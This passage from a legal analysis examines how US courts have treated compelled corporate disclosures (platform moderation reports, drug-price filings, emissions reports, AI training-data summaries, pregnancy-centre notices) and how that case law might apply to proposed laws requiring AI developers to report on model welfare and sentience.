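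California settled and accepted a permanent injunction against the reporting provisions, according to Justia's *X Alleges New York’s “Stop Hiding Hate” Act Impinges Free Speech*. In March 2025, a federal trial court ruled that the law violated the First Amendment on its face and as applied to X.

### Reports about risks to children

On the same day as X's appeal, the same three judges heard a challenge to another California reporting requirement, from a 2022 law on online services that children are likely to use. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Smith (2024) again wrote the opinion and again found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment.

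Before offering a new service, a business had to assess eight things, including whether the design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful" content. It then had to document the risks and make a plan, with a timeline, to reduce or eliminate them before children used the service. The attorney general could ask to see the reports, but they were otherwise confidential.

California argued that the First Amendment did not cover the reports because they were confidential. Smith disagreed, because the Supreme Court has recognised that the First Amendment can apply even when the government is the only audience. He also rejected the argument that companies could measure exposure to harmful content without giving an opinion on what was harmful. For example, if a pupil researches eating disorders for a school project and a website then recommends more material on the subject, the business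 must decide which of that material is harmful before it can say whether its recommendations create a risk.

The requirement to reduce the risks weakened California's case because Smith thought it made businesses censor speech for the state. The reports did not appear to meet any of the *Bolger* factors for commercial speech, and a company's opinions about its service were not commercial speech just because the service made money. The law therefore faced strict scrutiny, and California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging voluntary content filters, teaching families to use them or relying on existing criminal laws. Keeping the reports confidential reduced the burden on companies but made the reports less useful for informing the public. In a later appeal in the same case, the Ninth Circuit noted that the reporting requirement was still blocked.

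The opinion also contains the passage most useful to a state defending a welfare law. A group supporting California had warned that the ruling would endanger other risk assessments, and compared the children's law with the state's general privacy law, which requires businesses that handle the personal information of at least 10 million consumers to disclose figures such as how many people asked them to delete their data. Smith called those figures purely factual. He added that requiring businesses to measure and disclose certain kinds of risk to the government "might not create a problem". The problem in this case was that the risk concerned children's exposure to disfavoured speech.

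A welfare assessment concerns a different risk, that the model itself is faring badly, so a state could argue that its law falls on the acceptable side of Smith's distinction. But Smith's remark is tentative and was not needed to decide the case. It also refers to disclosure to the government, while all four sample clauses require publication. Smith separately objected that the children's law demanded "highly subjective opinions", and a developer asked for its best estimate of the probability that a model is sentient could make the same objection.

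### Texas, Florida and *Moody*

The Texas and Florida laws that Shubb relied on were more general than California's. Texas required platforms to disclose how they moderate and promote content, along with high-level statistics. Florida required them to disclose their standards and any changes to their rules. Neither state required a report on hate speech or any other named category, so Smith saw no compelling reason in the decisions on those laws to apply *Zauderer* to AB 587.

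In 2022, the Eleventh Circuit upheld Florida's general disclosure rules by treating social media use as a commercial transaction. The court reasoned that users give a platform their data for advertising in exchange for access to a forum, so the platform's moderation standards are part of that transaction. Florida and Texas also required platforms to explain individual removals to the affected users. The Eleventh Circuit blocked Florida's requirement as unduly burdensome, while the Fifth Circuit upheld Texas's.

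The Supreme Court agreed to review the rules on individual explanations but not those on general disclosures. In *Moody*, it set aside both appeals courts' judgments, so neither is binding now, but it did not reject their reasoning about general disclosures.

In *Moody*, the Court said that courts reviewing the individual explanations should ask whether "the required disclosures unduly burden expression". Goldman regards this as a mutant version of *Zauderer* and thinks Smith should have engaged with it. If it were the whole test, many welfare reports might pass, since a developer could publish its findings and still say whatever it liked about them. But one sentence is a weak basis for predicting how the Court would treat an entire reporting system.

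The Florida case is still unresolved. Judge Robert Hinkle first blocked the law in 2021. In June 2026 he refused to decide the case for either side without a trial, even though he had said the law was "literally impossible" to obey, according to the technology blog Techdirt (Masnick, 2026). A welfare law that covered many kinds of developer could lead to a similarly long dispute over what it required of each.

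### Two New York laws

New York passed its Hateful Conduct Law after a gunman murdered ten Black people at a Buffalo supermarket in May 2022 and broadcast part of the attack online. The law requires social media networks to publish a policy on how they will respond to reports of hateful conduct. It defines hateful conduct to include using a network to "vilify" or "humiliate" a group based on race, religion or certain other characteristics.

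In the Second Circuit's *Volokh v. James* (2025), Judge Beth Robinson wrote that the law's validity depended on what it required. If it let a network publish whatever moderation policy it had, *Zauderer* would apply and the law would survive. The policy would tell users about the terms of the service, and the network would be free to choose its contents, even to say that it had no formal policy and decided each case at its own discretion. Robinson accepted that a policy might be controversial, but she didn't consider it controversial that the network had that policy.

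The Second Circuit said the law would fail even intermediate scrutiny if networks instead had to address hateful conduct as the state defined it, because New York could inform users just as well with a neutral requirement and the state's definition covered protected speech such as satire. The court compared this version of the law to AB 587 and drew on the Ninth Circuit's reasoning.

Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented. He thought even a neutral requirement was unconstitutional, partly because it would cost more for sites that allow free-wheeling discussion and so attract more complaints. Robinson answered that the opposite was also plausible, since users might pick sites whose policies suited them and complain less, and the court had no evidence for either view.

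The Second Circuit asked New York's highest court which reading was correct. In June 2026, that court chose the narrower one, holding that networks do not have to follow the state's definition, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Online Hate Speech Law Clears First Amendment Hurdle* (2026). Under the Second Circuit's analysis, the policy requirement should now survive.

New York's other law, the Stop Hiding Hate Act of 2024, is much closer to AB 587. X sued over it too. According to Justia, X called the reporting provisions "a carbon copy" of California's and complained that legislators had refused to discuss changes after the Ninth Circuit's decision. Stempel (2026) reported for Reuters that X argued it faced lawsuits and large fines unless it disclosed highly sensitive and controversial speech.

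Judge John Cronan dismissed the suit on August 26, 2026. He treated the reports as commercial speech because they concern the terms of the transaction between platforms and users, and he found them factual and uncontroversial enough for *Zauderer* to apply. Mondaq attributes much of the difference from the Ninth Circuit to how Cronan read the statute, which requires platforms to report whether their current terms of service define a category such as hate speech. Cronan thought the answer would describe what a document contains, while Smith had thought it would reveal what the company believes.

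Cronan's decision has practical weight because he dismissed the case instead of only predicting who would win. It might not survive an appeal, because the Second Circuit has likened AB 587 to the unconstitutional reading of the Hateful Conduct Law, and the Stop Hiding Hate Act closely copies AB 587. New York can reply that its newer law names categories but lets each company define them or leave them undefined, although the same was true of AB 587. If the Second Circuit sided with Cronan, it would openly conflict with the Ninth Circuit, and the Supreme Court may eventually have to settle the matter, according to Mondaq.

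### Applying the platform cases to welfare reports

Moderation policies are editorial judgments about other people's speech, and in *Moody* the Supreme Court treated at least some such judgments as protected expression. A welfare assessment, by contrast, is about the developer's own product, and publishing it does not require the developer to remove anyone's posts or decide what children may read. The censorship concern that counted heavily against California's children's law is therefore much weaker here.

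The difference helps the state only in some respects. Cronan and the Second Circuit both relied on moderation policies being part of the terms of service. A welfare finding is not part of those terms, since a customer gets the same access to a model whatever its average self-rating. A state would do better to cite the product disclosures that the Second Circuit discussed alongside those policies, such as calorie counts on menus and mercury labels on light bulbs, which give facts about what a company sells. A developer would answer that a welfare finding, unlike a calorie count, depends on a disputed theory of what is being measured.

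The Ninth Circuit blocked AB 587's requirement to report statistics, along with its requirement to report definitions, because the state had specified the contentious categories that companies had to use. The sample results clause, which requires measurements of "expressed distress", could face a similar objection. A developer would have to decide whether a model that writes that it is frustrated by a failed task has expressed distress or only used a common phrase. The state could reduce the problem by requiring developers to publish the results of whatever tests they ran, under their own labels. That would resemble the neutral policy requirement the Second Circuit approved.

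A process disclosure comes closest to the alternatives Smith suggested, but his reasoning could still count against it. He noted that a platform with no definition of hate speech would face criticism for moderating too little. A developer that admits it has done no welfare assessment could face similar criticism, and its admission might suggest that it considers the question unimportant. But a bare "no" reveals little about the developer's reasons. The developer might doubt that its models can suffer, or it might lack the staff to test them.

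The conclusion clause most resembles the children's law. It requires the developer to assess possible harm and state what it will do about it, but does not order the developer to act. If the legislature also required changes to a model's training, a developer could argue that the state was interfering with how it chooses to make the model speak. That would bring back some of the editorial argument that a simple reporting duty avoids. The Ninth Circuit has since revisited the limits of its platform decisions in *PhRMA v. Stolfi*, on drug prices, and *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, on climate reports, where companies had to report on their own business instead of on other people's speech.

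## What have courts said about mandatory reports on prices, emissions and AI training data?

A 2018 Oregon law requires drug companies to explain large price increases. PhRMA, the industry's trade association, sued in 2019 and won in the trial court, but the Ninth Circuit reversed in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). Because the case was past the preliminary stage, Judge Lucy Koh, writing for the majority, decided whether the reporting requirement was valid rather than who was likely to win. Her opinion is one of the most useful a state could cite in defence of a welfare disclosure law, though parts of it would also help a developer challenging one.

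### What Oregon asks of drug companies

The law, HB 4005, applies when a drug costs at least $100 for a month's supply and its price has risen by 10% or more over the previous calendar year. The manufacturer must tell a state agency the drug's price, how long it has been on sale, what it costs to make and market, its profit, and the ten highest prices paid for it in other countries. The manufacturer must also report "the factors that contributed to the price increase", which under the agency's rules means a narrative explanation of all major financial and nonfinancial factors behind the decision to raise the price. The agency posts the reports on its website, but leaves out trade secrets unless the public interest requires their disclosure.

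The trial judge, Michael Mosman, treated the reports as commercial speech. He refused to apply *Zauderer*, because manufacturers had to speak on a controversial topic and justify their position on it. He then struck down the reporting requirement under *Central Hudson*, partly because Oregon had no data showing that it would lower drug prices.

### Why the price reports were commercial speech

Koh agreed that the speech was commercial, although the reports fit the usual tests badly. They aren't advertisements, and companies file them because the law requires it, not for profit. She thought the fault lay with the tests, which courts had designed for things a company chooses to tell the public. Applying them strictly to official reports would oddly give a company more protection against describing its price increases in one annual filing than against announcing them in every television advertisement.

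Koh asked instead whether the reports give people information about the terms of an actual or potential sale, and found that they do. They contain economic information about particular drugs on the market, and the legislature wanted buyers to use it to negotiate discounts.

A welfare report would also concern a particular product on the market, but little of it would be economic. Koh wrote that the information Oregon wants has "no independent expressive meaning" outside a commercial transaction. It would make little sense, she reasoned, to discuss a drug's distribution costs apart from its sale, whereas people argue about what counts as hate speech whether or not they use social media. Machine sentience is more like hate speech in this respect, since people who will never buy a chatbot subscription argue about whether AI systems can suffer. The contrast could therefore hurt a state that required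 welfare reports.

Test results are harder to classify. Mythos 5.1's average self-rating is tied to a product, since nobody would discuss the number apart from the model. But the people most interested in it probably want to learn about the model's inner life, if it has one, rather than decide whether to pay for the model.

Judge Carlos Bea dissented in part. He accepted that Oregon could ask for list prices, sales revenue and how long a drug had been on the market, but he would have struck down the parts of the law that he thought exposed a company's pricing strategy. In his view, a company that explains why it raised a price goes beyond the terms of the sale and gives its opinions. He also thought asking about costs implied that only higher costs could justify a higher price, and he complained that the majority's reasoning had no clear limit.

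Koh replied that sellers often explain price increases to customers, and cited a restaurant that used its menu to blame a surcharge on the cost of eggs. A manufacturer can report which factors it considered, as a matter of historical fact, without giving an opinion. Oregon had told the court that it would accept an answer as short as "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return". If readers found a message in Oregon's choice of questions, they would attribute it to the state, just as they know that the government chooses the categories on a nutrition label. The manufacturer could also reject the message in its own words.

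A developer could easily adapt Bea's objection, since a form for reporting how much distress a model expressed seems to assume that a model can be distressed. The state could reply, as Koh did, that the developer can fill in the form and add that it considers the exercise meaningless. But Koh also stressed that Oregon did not make companies describe their pricing in "value-laden, state-prescribed language", and "distress" is a more loaded term than "distribution costs".

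Her point about historical fact could be more useful to a state. If a developer decided against testing a model, or changed its training after a test, its reasons at the time are part of its history. Under *Stolfi*, a state could argue that reporting those reasons requires no new opinion. Under the sample conclusion clause, however, a developer that had never estimated the probability of sentience would have to produce an estimate to comply.

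### Must every required report face the same test?

Koh also questioned whether courts should treat a report to the government like a message to the public. Mandatory warnings on advertisements and notices in shops require one private party to speak directly to another, while tax returns and securities filings go to an agency, which may then publish them.

PhRMA argued that both are compelled speech and face strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. Oregon argued that a report to the government should face strict scrutiny only if it makes the company express a political or ideological message. Koh found Oregon's approach more convincing. The Eighth Circuit had used the same approach in a case about a tax form for cash payments, and the D.C. Circuit had used it in a case about investment managers' quarterly reports of their holdings.

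Koh also drew support from *Riley*, where the Supreme Court suggested that North Carolina could publish fundraisers' financial filings itself instead of making the fundraisers speak to donors. She reasoned that the Court was unlikely to have recommended this if the filings were as suspect as the speech to donors. She also warned that PhRMA's approach would endanger the annual public tax return in which US charities describe their missions and finances. A charity's account of its mission isn't commercial speech, so the requirement would then probably face strict scrutiny.

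Under Oregon's approach, a court could review a welfare report leniently even if it decided the report wasn't commercial speech. The state would only have to show that it did not demand a political or ideological statement. A developer that tells an agency whether and how it tested a model makes no such statement. An estimate of the probability that the model is sentient is a harder case because a company could see it as a technical guess or as taking sides in a moral dispute.

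Koh did not adopt Oregon's approach, however. She said the price law would survive under either approach, so her discussion is a recommendation to later judges. All four sample clauses also require the developer to address the public directly, and the stricter approach is already well settled for disclosures of that kind.

### How Oregon's law survived

Koh also did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied, because she found that the reporting requirement satisfied *Central Hudson*. Drug manufacturers know far more than their customers about what a drug costs and why, and Oregon had a substantial interest in narrowing that gap. The state is also a large customer, and its health authority spent more than $1.3 billion on prescription drugs in 2022 for people in its Medicaid and children's health programmes. Koh accepted that consumer curiosity is generally not a sufficient interest, but Oregon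 wanted to help buyers bargain on fairer terms.

Mosman had faulted Oregon for lacking evidence that its law would reduce prices. Koh answered that Oregon had never claimed the reports themselves would reduce prices. It had promised to inform the market, so the court should ask whether the reports did that. A state's description of its purpose can therefore determine how much it has to prove. If a legislature said that welfare reports would lead developers to treat their models better, a challenger could demand evidence of better treatment. If it said only that the reports would inform customers, the state would have less to prove but would still need to explain what customers could do with the information.

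PhRMA also objected that the law could expose trade secrets. Manufacturers had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets in their reports by December 2023, and the agency had released none. Koh noted that PhRMA cited no authority for considering confidentiality in the First Amendment analysis. PhRMA separately claimed that publishing the secrets would take companies' property without compensation. That claim failed too, and Bea agreed with that part of the result. An AI developer worried that its welfare results would reveal how it trains its models could have similar difficulty challenging an entire disclosure law.

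### The petition to the Supreme Court

The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case in October 2025, and PhRMA asked the Supreme Court to take it in February 2026, according to the Supreme Court docket for *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026). In its petition, PhRMA (2026) says the Ninth Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny to every government reporting requirement about a specific product and let the state win just by pointing to a gap in information. Oregon answers in its *Brief in Opposition* (2026) that the court applied settled law to particular facts and created no conflict with other appeals courts.

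xAI joined on PhRMA's side with Burnham, Mehes and colleagues' *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026). The brief warns that a government could demand any information it thinks consumers might find interesting, according to Morgan (2026), in *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*. That overstates what Koh held, because she said curiosity alone is generally not enough. But the worry has some basis. A seller nearly always knows more about its product than the buyer does, and an AI developer certainly knows more about its model than its customers do, so a state could claim an information gap in almost any industry.

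No ruling on the petition has been reported since the Court asked for the federal government's views in June 2026. PhRMA is asking the Court whether a report meant to correct "product-specific" information gaps should receive only intermediate scrutiny, according to SCOTUSblog's page on *PhRMA v. O'Day*. If the justices took the case and ruled for PhRMA on that question, a state defending a welfare report would lose its best precedent for treating reports about products as commercial speech.

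### California's emissions reports

On November 9, 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit panel ruled on two California climate laws in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change. The trial court had denied business groups a preliminary injunction against both laws.

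SB 253 sorts emissions into three groups. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as furnaces or trucks. Scope 2 covers emissions from the energy it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions connected with the business, including those of suppliers and customers.

Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, who had argued for a narrow reading of *Zauderer* in the San Francisco soda case, wrote the majority opinion. She held that Scope 1 and 2 reports are commercial speech because they contain facts about a company's own operations and bear on investment. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), she compared the reports to product warnings for investors, since high emissions can indicate a risk of lower returns. Like Koh, she used intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether *Zauderer* applied.

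California passed that test. The court credited studies finding that emissions fell by about 7% to 8% where companies had to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions. It also rejected the argument that California should have limited the law to public companies or estimated emissions itself.

Welfare findings are less closely connected to investment than emissions are. A state could argue that investors should know whether a model shows signs of distress because future laws might restrict how companies use such a model. But that argument depends on guessing what legislatures will do and how much it will cost, whereas investors can compare companies' emissions now.

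California won on Scope 1 and 2 emissions, but the court rejected its argument that the reports would counter misleading environmental advertising. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court found no evidence that companies that talk about climate change routinely mislead people, and it did not think that a company necessarily misleads anyone by lobbying against climate laws while using green branding. A state that justified welfare reports as a response to misleading claims about AI feelings would likewise need evidence of a pattern of such claims. One overconfident slogan, or a company's opposition to AI welfare laws, would probably not be enough.

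### Other companies' emissions

The court found that the requirement to report Scope 3 emissions probably violated the First Amendment. These figures describe what many other businesses and customers do, so the court thought they were too remote from the reporting company's own operations and its dealings with investors to be commercial speech, and it applied strict scrutiny.

Applying that test, the court doubted that the data would be accurate enough to justify the requirement when California could encourage voluntary reporting or produce estimates itself. A company would have to collect figures from its suppliers or rely on industry averages and other estimates. The state had also submitted no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reports reduce emissions.

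A developer that tests its own model is more like a company reporting its own emissions. But an airline that runs its customer service chatbot on a model licensed from an AI company would have to ask the developer for the findings, or guess, if the law made it report on the model's welfare. A welfare law that covered every business using AI would therefore invite the objection that defeated Scope 3.

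The concern about accuracy could affect developers as well. A company can measure the fuel it burns, but there is no agreed way to measure a model's welfare, and the ratings in Anthropic's interviews shifted with the interviewer's slant. If a court applied strict scrutiny to a requirement to disclose results, a challenger could argue that the numbers are too unreliable to inform anyone. It could also cite Anthropic's reports as proof that voluntary disclosure works. The state's best answer to the second argument would be that the other leading developers have not followed Anthropic's example.

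The Scope 3 ruling also suggests that the Ninth Circuit is far from adopting the approach Koh recommended. If the court had asked only whether the law demanded a political statement, the requirement might well have avoided strict scrutiny, because an estimate of a supplier's emissions isn't one. Instead, the court applied strict scrutiny once it decided that the speech wasn't commercial. A welfare report could fail the same way even if every number in it was neutral.

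### Climate risks and moral significance

SB 261 fared worst, because the court found the whole law likely unconstitutional. A company preparing the report would have to predict how future laws, lawsuits and damage to its reputation might affect it, and then consider how climate change should influence its business plans. The court considered those judgments very different from a record of past emissions. According to Morrison Foerster, the court thought the law made companies express subjective views on a politically contested subject within a framework set by the state. California could have encouraged companies to report voluntarily, or regulated emissions directly.

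Nguyen distinguished Scope 1 and 2 reports from the speech in cases such as *X Corp.*, noting that no company had to blame anyone, "assign moral significance to its emissions" or endorse the state's climate policy. A company can report its emissions even if it believes they do no harm.

It is less clear that a developer could report on welfare with the same detachment. Talking about something's welfare makes sense only if its life or condition can go well or badly for it, so a developer that shares Suleyman's view could argue that filling in a form about its model's welfare concedes that this is true of the model. The state would answer that the form covers only what the developer did and what the model wrote. Reporting how often a model chose a welfare intervention over helpfulness doesn't commit anyone to the view that the choice matters morally.

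That answer works less well for the conclusion clause, which has two parts. The first is an estimate of whether the model is sentient. Giving a 10% chance is not in itself a moral judgment, because a person could believe that a system feels pain and still deny that its pain counts for much. But the developer must also say what it will do as a result, which is hard to answer without deciding how much the model's interests count, and even answering "nothing" would reveal a position. Under SB 261, companies similarly had to report how they should respond to a risk as well as how large it was.

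At a preliminary stage of one suit, Nguyen's remark helped explain why one set of reports was commercial speech. It is not a separate legal test, but a lawyer for an AI developer would probably quote it, because moral significance is the main reason people want welfare findings published.

### What could change in the climate case

Judge Mark Bennett would have blocked the emissions requirements too. He thought a company's emissions report does not become commercial speech just because investors might find it useful, according to National Law Review. If his view prevailed, a state defending a mandatory AI welfare report would have to tie the findings to an actual sale, and showing that some customers or investors wanted to read the report would not be enough.

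The trial court must now decide whether SB 253 can stand without its Scope 3 requirement. If it can't, the Scope 1 and 2 requirements could fall too, even though the Ninth Circuit found them likely valid. The statute has a severability clause, which helps California. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) records that the US Chamber of Commerce called the ruling a victory, while the California attorney general's office defended the laws. Any petition for rehearing was due by November 23, 2026, unless the court extended the deadline, and no filing has been reported.

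### xAI and the training data summaries

xAI's challenge to AB 2013 is factually the closest case to a dispute over AI sentience disclosures, because it concerns what an AI developer must reveal about how it made a model. According to Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the law requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. Among other things, the summary must identify the datasets' sources or owners, give their size, and state whether they include copyrighted material or personal information. It must also describe how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose, so developers must write a short explanation as well as a list.

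Judge Bernal refused to block the law in March 2026. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, doubted that *Zauderer* applied, and reviewed them under *Central Hudson*. The classification could somewhat help a state defending a welfare law, because Bernal evidently did not require the information to be a term of the sale. A customer can use a chatbot without knowing which datasets went into it.

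On appeal, xAI argues that AB 2013 unlawfully compels speech and discriminates against the company because of its viewpoint, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Governments can rarely justify viewpoint discrimination, so the second argument could lead a court to apply strict scrutiny even if the first does not. Developers could make that argument more easily against an AI welfare law if legislators said they wanted to embarrass developers who deny that AI can suffer.

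A brief supporting California, filed in July 2026 as *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), argues that commercial speech includes more than proposals to do business, and that the Ninth Circuit should review the summaries under *Zauderer*. That would be a better result for the state than Bernal's, because California would largely not have to prove that the summaries accomplish anything.

The Ninth Circuit heard argument on November 18, 2026, nine days after it decided *Sanchez*, and no decision has been reported since. Each side could use the climate ruling. California could say that a developer's choice of training data is part of its own operations, and that a summary of it assigns no blame. xAI could reply that Scope 1 and 2 reports counted as commercial speech only because they matter to investors, and that customers learn little about what they are buying from a list of datasets. It could also say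 that many datasets belong to other people, although the developer still decides which ones to use.

Transformer warns that nearly any disclosure law could be at risk if the court read the First Amendment strictly and found that AB 2013 violated it. The risk to other laws would depend on the court's reasoning. If xAI won because AB 2013 asked for too much detail, a legislature could require less. A ruling that facts about how a developer built its model are not commercial speech would threaten disclosure laws far more, because even a requirement to simply say whether a developer had tested a model's welfare could then face strict scrutiny in the Ninth Circuit.

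### Operational facts and compelled judgments

Under these rulings, a company has a weak objection when the state requires it to report what it did and the information matters to its customers or investors. Its objection is much stronger when it must predict the future, judge its own conduct by the state's standards or answer for other people's conduct. The Scope 3 ruling means that accuracy and neutrality aren't enough, because a court can still find that a number has too little to do with a transaction.

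A process disclosure would probably count as operational because it covers past events within the company, much as a disclosure about the choice of training data does. The term "welfare assessment" rests on a premise that some developers reject, but a developer need not accept that premise to say that it did not carry one out. It is less certain whether a court would see any connection to a sale, and the xAI appeal may help settle that.

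A requirement to disclose test results is harder to classify. The tests are the developer's own and the scores are historical facts, so the scores resemble Scope 1 emissions, at least if developers can use their own labels. But they are less closely tied to a purchase than a drug price is, and a court that focused on this weakness could treat them like Scope 3 emissions. For now, intermediate scrutiny seems somewhat more likely than strict scrutiny if the law covers only companies that sell the models they test.

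The conclusion clause resembles SB 261. It requires the developer to give a numerical estimate of something it cannot observe and announce a response, on a subject where the answer reflects moral views. *Stolfi* might protect a narrower duty to report an estimate the developer had already made, because it would be a historical fact that the estimate exists. The clause as written is likely to face strict scrutiny.

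A scripted statement requires no judgment or record from the developer, so the distinction doesn't fit it well. The developer would deliver the state's message to the public, which is the kind of direct disclosure that Koh contrasted with a filing. Oregon's law survived partly because manufacturers could describe their prices in their own words, and the Scope 1 and 2 requirements survived partly because companies did not have to endorse the state's position. A developer required to post the sample notice could add a rebuttal but could not reword the notice.

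## What makes a required statement "controversial"?

A state that wants the lenient *Zauderer* test has to show that the statement it requires is "uncontroversial". The main guidance on that word comes from *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018), in which the U.S. Supreme Court refused to apply the test to a notice that mentioned abortion. The Court explained in only one sentence why the subject mattered, and lower courts have since read "uncontroversial" in at least three ways.

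### Two notices for pregnancy centres

In 2015 California passed a law aimed at crisis pregnancy centres, which offer free services to pregnant women and try to dissuade them from having abortions. Licensed clinics that mainly provided family planning or pregnancy-related care had to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost contraception, prenatal care and abortion to eligible women, and give them a phone number for these services. Clinics in the state's family planning programme were exempt. Centres with no medical licence and no licensed medical provider had to disclose both facts at the entrance, in a waiting area and in all advertising.

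The Ninth Circuit upheld the notice for licensed clinics as a regulation of "professional speech", meaning what professionals tell their clients based on expert judgment. Several appeals courts had given such speech less protection. Justice Thomas, writing for five of the nine justices, refused to recognise the category. He reasoned that it would cover almost anyone who needs a licence to provide a personal service, so a state could weaken a group's speech rights just by licensing the group. One court had already applied the category to fortune tellers. Thomas left open whether there might be a persuasive reason to recognise it. For now, a state probably couldn't reduce an AI developer's protection merely by requiring it to have a licence.

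Thomas accepted that the Court had given professionals' speech less protection in two situations. Under *Zauderer*, a state may require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech, and it may also regulate professional conduct in ways that incidentally affect speech, for example by making doctors obtain informed consent before an operation. He thought the notice for licensed clinics fitted neither situation. Clinics had to give it to every client, including those who wanted no medical procedure.

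Thomas gave two reasons why *Zauderer* did not apply. The notice "in no way relates to the services that licensed clinics provide", because it described the state's services instead, and those services included abortion, "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". He did not say whether either reason would have been enough alone. A challenger can therefore quote the remark about abortion as a rule about controversial topics, and a state can reply that the notice would have failed anyway because it advertised someone else's services.

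Thomas also found that the notice failed intermediate scrutiny. California said it wanted low-income women to know about its programmes, but the law left out most of the state's nearly 1,000 community clinics, and California could have advertised the programmes itself.

The notice for unlicensed centres failed on other grounds. Thomas did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied, because he thought the notice was unjustified and unduly burdensome even under that test. California had to prove that the problem it was addressing was real, not hypothetical. It had no evidence that women mistook the centres for licensed clinics, and its lawyer denied at the hearing that the law rested on any such confusion. The burden was also heavy, since a centre with a billboard that read "Choose Life" would have had to add 29 words from the government, in as many as 13 languages. The Court expressed no view on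 a similar requirement with better evidence or a lighter burden.

Thomas never called this notice controversial, although it applied to the same kind of organisation in the same national dispute. He left the question open, so this is only weak evidence of his view, but it suggests that a speaker's involvement in a heated dispute does not make every fact about the speaker controversial. Whether a centre has a medical licence is a fact about its own service and implies nothing about the morality of abortion.

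Justice Anthony Kennedy agreed with Thomas's opinion but added a warning, which three other justices joined, about an issue Thomas had not decided. Kennedy thought the law appeared to discriminate by viewpoint, because it made centres that oppose abortion promote the state's preferred message and contradict "their most deeply held beliefs".

### The assurance and the dissent

Thomas tried to limit the decision's effect on other disclosure laws, writing that the Court was not questioning health and safety warnings "long considered permissible", or required product information that is factual and uncontroversial. That assurance gives less protection to new warnings, such as a notice about AI welfare, than to familiar ones.

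Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with three colleagues, thought the assurance would mostly invite lawsuits, because Thomas had not explained how to tell a protected warning from an unprotected one. California, for example, had partly justified its own notice on health grounds. Breyer pointed out that nearly every disclosure law dictates what someone must say. California requires hospitals to tell parents about child seat belts, and New York City requires signs by lifts showing where the stairs are. Neither rule clearly concerns the speaker's own services.

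Breyer would have upheld both notices. He thought the notice for licensed clinics did relate to their services, since a woman who learns that the state offers free prenatal care may decide not to get it from the clinic. He accepted that abortion is controversial, but said the availability of state help was neither a moral claim nor "a fact of debatable truth". He also argued that the law should be even-handed. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Court had let Pennsylvania make doctors tell women seeking abortions about printed material on adoption and help with childbirth, and Breyer saw no convincing reason why California could not require information about abortion. Thomas replied that Pennsylvania's rule was part of obtaining consent to a medical procedure.

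### Three meanings of the word

On the topic reading, a statement is controversial if its subject is politically heated, even if everyone agrees the statement is accurate. On the truth reading, it is controversial if informed people disagree about its accuracy. On the side-taking reading, it is controversial if making it puts the speaker on one side of a heated dispute, especially if the speaker opposes that side.

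Thomas's wording favours the topic reading, because he called abortion a controversial "topic" and identified nothing inaccurate in the notice. But he had earlier stressed that the clinics were "devoted to opposing" abortion, which fits the side-taking reading, as does Kennedy's concurrence. The truth reading explains the result least well. West Virginia and ten other states said in a February 2026 brief that nobody could readily debate the truth of the telephone number the clinics had to give out.

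West Virginia favours the topic reading, but concedes that the Court never explained how to measure whether a topic is controversial enough. This gap is serious because a country-of-origin label touches on trade policy and a calorie count touches on the politics of obesity, so a judge who applied the reading strictly could take many ordinary labels outside *Zauderer*. Thomas's assurance about product disclosures suggests that the Court did not want that.

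Before *NIFLA*, some judges treated "uncontroversial" as adding almost nothing to "purely factual". In a 2012 tobacco case, the Sixth Circuit held that *Zauderer* depends on whether a disclosure conveys factual information, regardless of the emotion or controversy it provokes. Three years later, the D.C. Circuit disagreed, saying that the two terms must mean different things. *NIFLA* makes the Sixth Circuit's position hard to maintain, because the notice about state programmes was accurate but still fell outside the *Zauderer* test.

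### Phone radiation

In *CTIA* (2019), Judges Fletcher and Friedland disagreed about a notice that Berkeley, California, required phone shops to give customers. Shops had to tell them that phones must meet federal guidelines on exposure to radio waves, that exposure might exceed those guidelines if they carried a connected phone in a pocket or bra, and that the phone's manual explained how to use it safely. Manufacturers already had to publish similar information. Apple, for example, had warned in the manual for an early iPhone that exposure might exceed the guidelines if the phone was within 15 millimetres of the body.

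The dispute was over what it meant to exceed the guidelines. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had set its limits about 50 times below the level at which researchers had seen harm in laboratory animals. It said a phone could exceed them without being unsafe.

Fletcher upheld the notice for the Ninth Circuit because the text was literally true. According to Courthouse News, he did not think *NIFLA* made a factual statement controversial just because someone could tie it to a controversial issue. He thought the pregnancy clinics had won because California's notice favored one side of a heated political controversy and forced them to convey a message at odds with their mission. Phone shops did not have to take sides in any such dispute.

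West Virginia argues that no straightforward reading of *NIFLA* supports this interpretation. That goes too far, because Justice Thomas did note that the clinics were devoted to opposing abortion, but he did not say that a statement must conflict with the speaker's mission to be controversial.

Michelle Friedland dissented on different grounds. She thought Berkeley was making shops give false and misleading information about their own products. Each sentence might be accurate, but a customer who read the whole notice would conclude that carrying a phone in a pocket was dangerous, and the city had not tried to prove that. In 2020 a trial judge struck down the ordinance because it conflicted with federal regulation, which left the free speech ruling in place.

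### Cancer warnings

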